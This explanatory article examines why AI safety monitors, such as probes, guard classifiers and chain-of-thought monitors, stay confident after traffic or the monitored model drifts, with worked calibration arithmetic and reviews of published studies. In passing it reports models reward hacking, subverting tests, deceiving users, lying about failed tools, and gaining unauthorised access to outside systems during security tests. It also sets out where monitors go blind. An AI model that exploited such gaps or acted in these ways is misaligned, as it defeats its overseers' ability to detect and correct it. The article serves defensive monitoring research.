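# Why AI monitors stay confident after the system they watch has changed

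## What a monitor reports and what can change around it

An AI monitor scores the inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity of another AI system to catch deception, misuse or unusual behaviour. Developers of large language models run monitors alongside their public models because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop people from getting around the refusals. When a monitor flags something, the developer's system may block the reply, pass the request to a weaker model, or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

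A developer fits a monitor on the examples available at the time. Afterwards, users change what they ask for, the developer updates the monitored model, and the company may change its rules about what counts as harmful. A frozen monitor, one that is not updated after fitting, keeps producing scores in the same format. These scores are often as confident as before, even where they have become wrong.

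### Four kinds of monitor

An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while turning a prompt into a reply. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built probes to spot requests for help with biological weapons and trained them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get such help and half harmless. Each probe outputs a single number between 0 and 1. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation. The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size.

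A text classifier takes the text of the request, the reply or both, and returns a probability that it is harmful. Anthropic guards its model Claude Fable 5 against misuse in biology this way. When the classifier flags an exchange, the system sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Text classifiers can also be combined with probes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, where a probe and a text classifier work together.

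Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. A second language model can act as a monitor by reading this reasoning, sometimes along with the model's actions, and judging whether it shows some kind of misbehaviour. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4o read a stronger model's reasoning during coding tasks and look for reward hacking, which means earning a passing score through a loophole instead of doing the work. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that such monitors have caught models subverting tests, deceiving users and giving up on problems.

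An anomaly detector needs no examples of bad behaviour because it measures how far a new item lies from a set of normal ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) presents one for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. The detector computes the mean and standard deviation of the activations over successful runs only. It then scores each step of a new run by its distance from that mean in standard deviations, averaged over several thousand dimensions. The run's score is the highest score among its steps. This score is a distance, not a probability. A high value means that the run is unfamiliar, but not necessarily that anything went wrong.

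### From activation to verdict

The probe has the simplest arithmetic, so it is worth following one item through it. A prompt gives one activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a basic probe averages these into a single vector x. Training has fixed a vector of weights w and a constant b. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b, which gives the logit:

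z = w·x + b

Suppose there are only three activations (a real model has thousands), with x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (2, 0.5, 1) and b = −1. The logit is then 4 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 3. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the logit to a value between 0 and 1. Here σ(3) is about 0.95, which is the probe's probability that the prompt is harmful. The system flags any item that scores above a set threshold, so if the threshold is 0.9, the verdict is "harmful".

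Confidence is the probability the monitor gives to its own verdict. The monitor would flag a prompt with a logit of 3 as harmful with 95% confidence, and pass one with a logit of −3 as harmless with the same confidence. Each extra unit of logit multiplies the odds that the prompt is harmful by about 2.7, so a logit of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 and a logit of 6 means odds of about 400 to 1.

Where to set a monitor's threshold depends on how much false alarms matter compared with missed detections. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold so that 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind would exceed it. For the probes that screen prompts to Google's Gemini, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) weights false alarms on ordinary traffic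 ten times as heavily as missed attacks, since attacks are rare. Anthropic gave more weight to avoiding missed detections when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It accepted that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests, and they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

### Counting the errors

The invented counts below describe one monitor in three settings. For simplicity, every flag carries a stated confidence of 99%.

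| | Test set | Live traffic | Live traffic after drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless items | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Bad items flagged | 900 | 90 | 30 |
| Harmless items flagged | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Stated confidence of each flag | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 98.9% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
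| Share of all verdicts that are correct | 94.5% | 99.0% | 98.9% |

Recall is the share of bad items that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Both are the same on the test set and in live traffic, but calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that turn out correct, changes. On the test set, calibration is nearly perfect for the flags, with a stated confidence of 99% and 98.9% of them correct. In live traffic, where one item in a thousand is bad, the stated confidence is the same but eleven flags out of twelve are wrong. The last row is close to useless when bad items are this rare, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

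AUC, short for "area under the curve", is missing from the table because it does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad item scores above a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two bad items score 0.9 and 0.6, and three good ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad item scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If every score is halved, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a threshold of 0.5 that used to catch both bad items now catches neither. A high AUC after a change therefore does not prove that the monitor in service still works. Cunningham and colleagues worried that ordinary AUC is a poor guide to performance at low false-positive rates, so they computed the area on a logarithmic scale, over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

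### What can change

The traffic and the monitored model can both change while the monitor stays frozen. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that today's deployed models do not learn from their conversations. Their weights stay fixed until the developer ships an update, and outsiders learn little about how often that happens. The model therefore changes only at updates, which the developer, at least, can date, while traffic can change on any day without notice.

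Monitors differ in which changes affect them. A new model version doesn't change the input to a classifier that reads only users' prompts, but it can change everything a probe reads. Reasoning monitors also depend on the model they watch. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that researchers worry legible reasoning may be fragile to changes in training methods and data. OpenAI found no material decline in two of its large training runs, but two runs are limited evidence.

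Drift is any change over time in the data a monitor receives or in what that data means. Statisticians classify it by what stays constant. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) sets out the usual taxonomy, and its main types also apply to monitors.

Input shift (covariate shift) occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, changing only the language. Their text classifier flagged none of them, but when they added an anomaly detector that measures distance between activations, the combination flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the combination flagged 7.6%.

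In class-mix shift (label shift), the share of bad items changes, but bad items and good items each look the same as before. Many monitors undergo this shift on their first day in service. Half of Cunningham and colleagues' training prompts were harmful, but they assume that harmful requests make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. The share could later jump, for instance when a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) spreads on a forum.

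*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish class-mix shift from input shift using the data alone. For example, a sudden run of high-scoring biology prompts might come from more attackers or from the start of the university term. An operator without labels cannot tell which, and the two causes call for opposite responses.

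Meaning shift (concept shift) is a change in the correct label for the same monitor input. Fable 5's biology safeguards went through one in August 2026. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology queries at launch, but it rewrote the classifier's rules to allow many everyday health and educational questions. It then retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. A frozen copy of the launch classifier would still block many requests that the new rules allow. Not all of the improvement comes from the new rules, since Anthropic knew from the start that many of the blocked requests were harmless. A similar mismatch can exist from the outset when a company uses an off-the-shelf classifier. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) observe in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that such a classifier's decisions reflect the policy it learned in training,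 which is not necessarily the deploying company's policy. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of shift, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels.

Representation drift affects only monitors that read activations. After an update, the model produces different activations for the same text. Suppose the prompt from the worked example now gives x = (−0.5, −1, 0). With the old w and b, the logit is −2.5, so the probe classifies the request as harmless with 92% confidence, though it used to flag the same request with 95% confidence. An activation vector that used to come from harmful requests may also now come from innocent ones, in which case there is a meaning shift too.

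### Why errors stay hidden

None of this would matter much if the operator learned the right answer a day after each verdict. In the last column of the table, recall has fallen from 90% to 30%, but the operator sees 1,030 flags instead of 1,090, and chance alone moves a total of that size by around 33 in either direction. A spot check doesn't help much either. After the fall in recall, someone who reads 1,000 unflagged items at random still has only an even chance of finding even one miss.

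Users also complain about false alarms, which get in their way. Someone who has just extracted dangerous instructions has no reason to report that the monitor failed to catch them. The unsolicited feedback a developer receives is therefore mostly about false alarms.

Correct labels can also come very late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The company was searching its own logs for a known kind of event, but its first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the cases. The fourth dated from January 2026 and was found only in August, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass escalated 9.2 million of these to Claude for review,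 which turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Where no true labels exist, developers often measure one monitor against another. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after replying. At a 1% false-positive rate, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged. Because the 78% measures agreement with that classifier, it doesn't count misuse that both missed. Monitors do have such blind spots. Since June, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

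### Three grades of evidence

Labelled data from real drift is scarce, so many studies use a substitute, and how much one can conclude from their results depends on that substitute.

The weakest evidence comes from added noise. The experimenter adds random numbers to the activations or embeddings (vectors that represent texts) that a working monitor reads, and records when the monitor fails. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulates model updates this way and argues that its results probably understate the real danger, since new architectures and training data change more than added noise can imitate. The experiment does not show this, though it may be true. A real update might also leave intact the few directions that a probe uses, and then noise would overstate the danger.

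Constructed shifts are more informative. The experimenter keeps some kind of real text out of the training data and tests on it afterwards. Feng and colleagues withheld seven kinds of failure. Their text classifier, built on a 9-billion-parameter model, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind and on average about 31% of the withheld ones (the paper's own average of 38.8% includes the familiar kind). Rates for the withheld kinds ranged from 82.7% for assistants that try to control the user down to 0.6% for assistants that lie about missing or failed tools and zero for insecure code. Sandoval and Topcu likewise simulated ten attack campaigns, each from a harm category absent from training. In such tests, the labels are known and the cause of a failure is clear. But the researchers choose what to withhold, so the size of the drop depends partly on their choice and does not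 predict what will happen in a given month of traffic.

The strongest evidence comes from testing a monitor across a real update or a real gap in time, for instance by fitting a probe on one release of a model and testing it on the next, or by fitting a classifier on one period's traffic and testing it on a later period's. Deployment figures often lack this before-and-after comparison. Anthropic reports that its combined system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over one month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a single average over a month cannot show whether the monitor was getting worse.

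## How a score stays high after the monitor stops working

A probe's confidence depends only on how far an item lies from the probe's decision boundary, the set of activation vectors for which the logit w·x + b is zero. Training fixes this boundary. An item far from it on the harmful side gets a confidence near 100%, whether or not the training data contained anything like it.

The small probe from the earlier example, with w = (2, 0.5, 1) and b = −1, gave the activations (2, −1, 0.5) a logit of 3, or 95% confidence. It gives the activations (102, −1, −199.5) the same confidence, because their logit is also 204 − 0.5 − 199.5 − 1 = 3. The second vector is far from the first, but in a direction parallel to the boundary, and moving in that direction never changes the score. Doubling the original activations moves them away from the boundary, which raises the logit to 7 and the confidence to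 99.9%, even if no training example had activations that large.

### Confidence far from the training data

The same thing happens in ReLU networks, a large class of neural networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input eventually drives such a network's confidence towards 100%. The units in a ReLU network turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. As long as the same units stay at zero, the network only multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds constants. The input space therefore splits into a finite number of regions, each with one formula of this kind.

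The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. After finitely many crossings, a line going outwards from the origin must stay in one last region. There, doubling the input roughly doubles the gap between the highest class score and the others. As this gap grows, the softmax function, which extends the sigmoid to more than two classes, gives a confidence that approaches 100%. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in that region.

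Hein and colleagues also multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they trained the second network to be unsure about noise, the median rose to 45.3, but large enough factors still produced high confidence.

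The theorem does not apply directly to real images, because their pixel values have a limited range. Developers also often normalise activations before a probe reads them, which limits their size. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that a drifting monitor will become certain of everything, but it does remove the main reason to expect confidence to fall on unfamiliar inputs. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each score depends on the input's distance from the training examples. Hein and colleagues show that this network's confidence falls to the level of a guess when an input is far from all of them.

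### Three changes, worked through

We can calculate exactly how a change affects confidence in a hypothetical monitor. Half of the items it scores are bad. Its logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, and the mean is +2 for bad items and −2 for good ones. The monitor flags every item with a logit above 0.

This monitor starts out perfectly calibrated. For two normal distributions with means +m and −m and a common standard deviation s, the true log-odds that an item with logit z is bad are 2mz/s². Here m = 2 and s = 2, so the log-odds are 2 × 2 × z/4 = z, and the sigmoid of z is the true probability that the item is bad. The table shows the monitor before and after three separate changes.

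| | Before | Translation | Noise | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit, bad items | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Mean logit, good items | −2 | −6 | −2 | +2 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Recall | 84% | 16% | 69% | 16% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 0.1% | 31% | 84% |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 84% | 58% | 69% | 16% |
| Average confidence | 84% | 91% | 88% | 84% |
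| Share of errors made with over 90% confidence | 11% | 55% | 48% | 55% |

In the translation, every logit moves by −4. This could happen if a model update adds the same vector d to all activations, because w·(x + d) + b equals the old logit plus w·d. All items keep their order, so AUC doesn't change. But most of the bad items are now on the harmless side of the boundary, as far from it as the good items used to be, so recall collapses. The good items have moved further into the harmless side, and the monitor correctly classifies them with an average confidence of 99%, up from 84%, which raises its average confidence overall.

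The noise adds a separate random amount to each logit, with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 3.5. It moves some items across the boundary and others further away from it. The average absolute value of the logits grows from about 2.3 to 3.6, and the sigmoid converts logits further from zero into higher confidence. The appendix to *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* similarly explains the confident errors in its noise experiment by noting that noise can flip a logit's sign without reducing its absolute value.

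In the reversal, bad items produce the logits that good items used to produce, and vice versa. This can happen to probes for true and false statements. The logits stay the same size on average, so confidence is exactly what it was. The monitor now gets 84% of its verdicts wrong, and more than half of those errors have a confidence above 90%.

### Average confidence as a health check

In the table, the monitor's average confidence rises in two cases and stays the same in the third, so an operator without labels who watches for a drop would miss all three failures. The reversal is the hardest to detect this way. When half of the items are bad, the distribution of scores is the same before and after the change, so no statistic computed from unlabelled scores could reveal it.

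Real traffic has far fewer bad items, which makes the average even less informative. Suppose one item in a thousand is bad. After the translation, the monitor misses 84 of every hundred bad items, up from 16. Yet its average confidence rises from 84% to 99% and its share of correct verdicts from 84% to 99.8%, which would look like a large improvement on a dashboard.

Average confidence would barely change even if confidence fell to 50% on every bad item, as one might hope. If one item in a thousand is bad, the average drops by 0.03 percentage points, less than the roughly 0.05 points by which chance alone moves an average over 100,000 items. Averaging only the flagged items doesn't help much, because most flags in live traffic are false alarms and the average would mainly reflect those.

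Somebody would notice some of these failures from the share of traffic the monitor flags. The translation cuts that share from 16% to 0.15%, and a full reversal would raise it to 84%. But if only the bad items' logits change, the number of flags stays almost the same, as in the earlier table of error counts.

### When confidence does fall

Classifiers often do become less confident on unfamiliar data. This happens when the change moves items towards the boundary, for example because the features the classifier relies on become fainter. Suppose the means of the invented monitor shrink from ±2 to ±1 and the standard deviation stays at 2. The share of correct verdicts then falls from 84% to 69%, but average confidence falls only from 84% to 80%, less than a third as much. Confidence falls too little because the true log-odds are now only z/2, while the sigmoid is still applied to z.

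Experiments show confidence falling on unfamiliar data. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained a text classifier on posts from ten of twenty newsgroups. With most of the methods they tried, its predictions were less certain on posts from the other ten groups, and less certain still on text from an unrelated source. In the noise experiment of *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, mean confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.73, but AUC fell to about 0.50.

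A fall in a classifier's confidence may reveal only part of the drop in its accuracy. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) used average confidence to estimate the accuracy of image classifiers on new data. On sketches, video frames and similar collections, accuracy was 23 percentage points lower on average than on the original test set, and the estimate was off by 9 points, so confidence reflected a good part of the drop. On ImageNet-A, a collection of images chosen because they fool a classifier, accuracy was 87 points lower and the estimate was off by 48. The ImageNet-A result seems the better guide to misuse, because attackers also keep the inputs that get past the monitor.

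Guillory and colleagues estimated accuracy better from the change in average confidence than from its level. They used labelled, artificially distorted images to learn how many points accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence. This cut the error in their estimates to 5 points on the ordinary collections, though it was still 39 points on ImageNet-A.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, tested similar estimates on several datasets, including CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic online comments. On that dataset, average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 17 points, and their own method, Average Thresholded Confidence, differed by 7. Their method uses old labelled data to pick a confidence level so that the share of items below it equals the error rate. The share of new items below that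 level is then the estimated error rate. On the invented monitor, this method would estimate accuracy at 92% after the translation (the true figure is 58%), 88% after the noise (69%) and 84% after the reversal (16%).

Average Thresholded Confidence shares this weakness with other methods of estimating accuracy. Garg and colleagues proved that old labelled data and new unlabelled data aren't enough to determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data without assumptions about the classifier or the shift. The same new inputs could have different correct labels, and the classifier's accuracy depends on which labels are correct. A method can therefore work well for years under one kind of shift and fail when a different kind occurs.

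### Why temperature scaling does not help

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for overconfidence. The developer divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, chosen to make the resulting probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. A T above 1 pulls all confidences towards 50%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest of the methods it compared and often the most effective. That result holds for new data of the same kind as the data used to choose T.

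The invented monitor was perfectly calibrated before any of the changes, so its best temperature was 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. No other temperature could have corrected a verdict, because dividing a logit by a positive number never changes its sign. After the noise, the true log-odds are 2 × 2 × z/16 = z/4, so a temperature of 4 would restore calibration exactly. But the developer would need new labels to find that temperature, and the monitor would still be wrong 31% of the time.

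No positive temperature can correct the other two changes. After the translation, the true log-odds are z + 4, so the developer has to add 4 to every logit or, equivalently, lower the threshold to −4. After the reversal, the true log-odds are −z, so the temperature would have to be negative.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, in its discussion of label shift, that a change in the share of bad items also requires adding a constant to the log-odds. If the share falls from one half to one in a thousand, as it did between the test set and live traffic in the earlier error counts, the true log-odds of every item drop by about 6.9.

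Experiments are consistent with the algebra. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group verdicts by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the gaps. For image classifiers, Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling kept this error low under mild distortions, but the error grew significantly under stronger ones. They also tested a click predictor using a set of 37 million online advertisements, randomly replacing some of the category labels it took as input. In that test, the rescaled probabilities were worse than the unscaled ones.

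Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, ran the test on guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. They chose each temperature on one benchmark and applied it to the others. For Llama-Guard, calibration error fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on the chosen benchmark, but the average over the other six prompt benchmarks fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. When the models judged replies, using a temperature chosen on another benchmark lowered the error of several by a few points, but raised the error of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated one, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

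### Monitors that are language models

Some language models used as monitors, called guard models, answer with a single word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the developer computes the confidence from the logits of the two words. When there are only two options, the confidence is the sigmoid of the difference between their logits. It has the same form as a probe's confidence, and the three changes affect it in the same way.

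In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, and all nine guard models had an average calibration error of at least 10%. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% even though it classified well, with an F1 score (which combines recall and the share of flags that are correct) of 92.8%. Calibration error also depended on which model had written the replies. For Llama-Guard, it ranged from 10.5% on replies from Llama2 to 49.4% on replies from a model called Solar. Replacing the monitored model can therefore make a frozen guard model's confidence less reliable, even though the guard model reads only text.

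Newer guard models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured a calibration error of 0.14 for Qwen3Guard. They blame the training method, which encourages shortcuts by rewarding a model for getting one word right. In one example, moving the phrase "credit card details" within the prompt could flip the verdict.

Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then compares the two. This reduced the error to 0.09. But the comparison also discards information about how familiar the text is. If the log-probabilities are −900 and −906, the text is extremely unusual under both labels, yet the difference of 6 gives a confidence of 99.8%. Lek and colleagues add a training term that rewards high probability for the text under its correct label, but the score used in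 deployment is still the difference between the two log-probabilities.

The other way is to ask the model for a number, such as "90% sure". A monitor that reads another model's reasoning may well report its confidence like this. The model generates this number as text, and no formula connects it to a boundary or to the logits behind the verdict, so we cannot predict its response to drift the way we can predict a probe's.

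The evidence so far is discouraging, though much of it comes from question answering rather than monitoring. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports a small model that solved 13.79% of a set of mathematics problems with a calibration error of 0.77. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, and that they gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. A monitor that has to rate the verdict it has just given may also be overconfident.

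*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate directions in the models' activations for how likely an answer is to be correct and how confident the model claims to be. When a model solved a problem and rated itself in the same reply, the cosine similarity between the two directions went from +0.26 to −0.63, making them largely opposite. A probe that reads the first direction may therefore estimate correctness better than the model's own statement does. But such probes also have trouble with shift. *Confidence Before Answering* found that their gains in calibration did not reliably carry over from mathematics to code and factual questions.

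Language models that grade other models' answers do work closer to a monitor's, and they are overconfident too. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that these judges express far more confidence than their accuracy justifies. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes judges that changed their preference when two passages swapped places and were highly confident both times. That confidence came from token probabilities, so the problem is not limited to the confidence a model states in its answer.

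*CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state better-calibrated confidence. Part of the gain carried over to science and trivia questions, although clear errors remained. But a method's performance on familiar data doesn't reliably predict how well it will transfer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested one calibrator that did well on familiar data. On a different kind of mathematics problem, it did worse than the raw token probabilities it was meant to improve.

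Since a monitor's own confidence is so unreliable, a second model could estimate whether each verdict is right. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried this in *CorrectGuard* with three guard models and thirteen datasets, always testing on a dataset the second model had not seen. For the weakest guard model, the best version raised accuracy to 84%, from 58% when every verdict was trusted. For Qwen3Guard, it helped on only about half the datasets.

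Some of their second models also gave a probability that the verdict was right. These probabilities became less calibrated on unseen data but still ranked verdicts usefully. Faulkner and colleagues could keep the highest-ranked 37.5% to 52% of verdicts with an error rate of 15%. An operator would again need labels to find the cut-off that gives 15% on a new kind of traffic.

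## Activation probes after the monitored model is updated

A developer who updates a model can keep the old probe only if the new version still represents harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. In published tests, some frozen probes failed completely and others lost almost no performance. Much of the difference comes from how the experimenters changed the activations and whether they measured the probe's ranking of prompts or its verdicts at a fixed threshold.

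### A simulated collapse

The noise experiment in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* used 10,000 online comments from the Civil Comments collection, half of them toxic. The researchers ran each comment through two Qwen language models, took the activations at the last token as its embedding, and scaled this vector to length 1. They then fitted a logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe, to 7,000 of the embeddings and froze its weights.

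The researchers altered the 2,000 test embeddings directly instead of updating either model. In one version, they added a separate random number to each coordinate of each embedding. In another, they added the same vector to every embedding, and in the third, they applied the same random rotation to all of them. Each time, they scaled the results back to length 1.

Before any change, the classifier had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered it by less than 5%. At a standard deviation of 0.028, AUC was 0.4975, no better than guessing, and it stayed around 0.50 to 0.52 as the noise grew further. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but mean confidence fell only to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 80%. The fixed vector and the rotation degraded the classifier about as much as the noise did, with AUC ending between 0.46 and 0.52 in every version.

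The researchers also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. With Qwen-0.6B, which was not instruction-tuned, 12.3% of comments lay closer to the centre of the wrong class, compared with 18.7% with Qwen-4B-Instruct. But Qwen-4B-Instruct is also almost seven times as large, so the comparison cannot show that instruction tuning caused the difference.

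### Checking the collapse against its formulas

The paper gives a formula for each kind of drift, so we can check whether the results fit. The calculations that follow are not from the paper.

Noise of 0.02 turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. Each of the 896 coordinates gets its own random number, so the noise vector's length is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, and in so many dimensions random noise is almost always nearly perpendicular to the embedding. The researchers describe the noise as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about 1 degree, which would be right if the whole noise vector had a length of 0.02.

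The researchers explain the collapse with a signal-to-noise ratio, the square of a typical logit divided by the variance that the noise adds to it. They get a ratio of 2.79 for noise of 0.02, and they treat about 3 as the limit below which classification degrades to chance. But at a ratio of 2.79, a typical logit is √2.79, or 1.67, standard deviations of the noise away from zero, so the noise changes its sign only about 5% of the time, compared with the 50% that would reduce classification to chance.

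Their calculation also ignores that they divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting the classifier. For vectors of length 1 with 896 coordinates, that standard deviation is typically at most 0.033, so noise of 0.02 is large by comparison. The true ratio may therefore be much lower than 2.79, and serious damage is plausible.

Even then, the damage should grow gradually, because doubling the noise doubles the random amount it adds to each logit. The last column of the table shows how low AUC could fall, assuming the logits are roughly normal within each class, AUC starts at 0.85, and noise of 0.01 lowers it by at most 5 points.

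| Noise per coordinate | Length of the noise vector | Turn of the embedding | Reported AUC | Lowest AUC to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 17° | at least 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 31° | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.028 | 0.8 | 40° | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 72° | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.56 |

The result for the fixed vector is the hardest to explain. Adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same amount to every logit, as in the translation described earlier, and leaves the ranking unchanged. Scaling the embeddings back to length 1 can change the ranking, but only slightly, because a random vector of length 0.15 changes an embedding's length by only about 1%, and by nearly the same amount for all comments. AUC should therefore barely change, but the paper reports a collapse, so the formula and the result seem to come from different experiments.

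The paper also has smaller discrepancies. The text gives a calibration error of 22.6% at the strongest drift and 56% accuracy for verdicts with 90% confidence, but the caption of the calibration plot gives 26.9% and 36%. The paper lists 1,024 coordinates for Qwen3-4B, while *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) lists 2,560.

The experiment still illustrates how a classifier can fail while staying confident, but it does not establish how large an update has to be before that happens. The researchers caution in an appendix that their procedure "may not reflect real model update drift mechanisms", and they list the size of drift in production updates as an open question.

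### Real successors of four models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes on real updates to four base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. The four models, three Qwen2.5 and one Llama 3.1, have 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each has two public successors, an instruction-tuned chat model from its developer and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its stronger model R1.

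Tsatsos fitted each probe to the base model's activations on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words. One prompt might ask how to kill a computer process, and another how to kill a person. He tested each probe only on types of prompt that he had left out of its training data. Without refitting the probes, he then applied them to the two successors. He also tried the probes on prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of toxic requests and of harmless requests that sound harmful.

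Tsatsos measured how far the representation had moved by computing a "safety direction" for each model, which points from its average activation on safe prompts to its average activation on unsafe ones. The table gives the range across the four model families.

| | Distilled successors | Instruction-tuned successors |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the safety direction | 30.5° to 35.1° | 17.1° to 33.6° |
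| Change in AUC on XSTest | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Change in AUC on OR-Bench | −0.015 to +0.042 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

The probes ranked XSTest prompts about as well after the switch as before it, when their AUCs were 0.88 to 0.93. The test is small, though. For one family, the stated margin of error allows an AUC loss of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos notes that these margins are too narrow. All four distilled models also come from the same recipe.

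His results also bear on the claim about instruction tuning. He fitted a new probe to each successor, which was the same size as its base model. In all eight cases, the new probe separated the prompts slightly better than the original probe had on the base model.

In an earlier run, Tsatsos compared the activations that the base and distilled models produced for the same prompt. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, which corresponds to angles of 16 to 38 degrees. In the Civil Comments experiment, noise of 0.02 rotated embeddings by about 31 degrees. The two changes were similar in size by this rough measure, but the noise reportedly reduced the classifier to guessing, while distillation barely affected the ranking.

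### Why a shared change can spare a probe

Suppose an update changes every activation vector x in the same way, by multiplying it by a matrix M and adding a vector c. The old probe then gives the logit

w·(Mx + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·x + (w·c + b)

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side is the logit of a different probe reading the old activations, with weights Mᵀw and constant w·c + b. Using the old probe on the new model therefore amounts to using an altered probe on the old model. The constant has no effect on the ranking. If Mᵀw still points roughly from safe prompts towards unsafe ones, the ranking survives.

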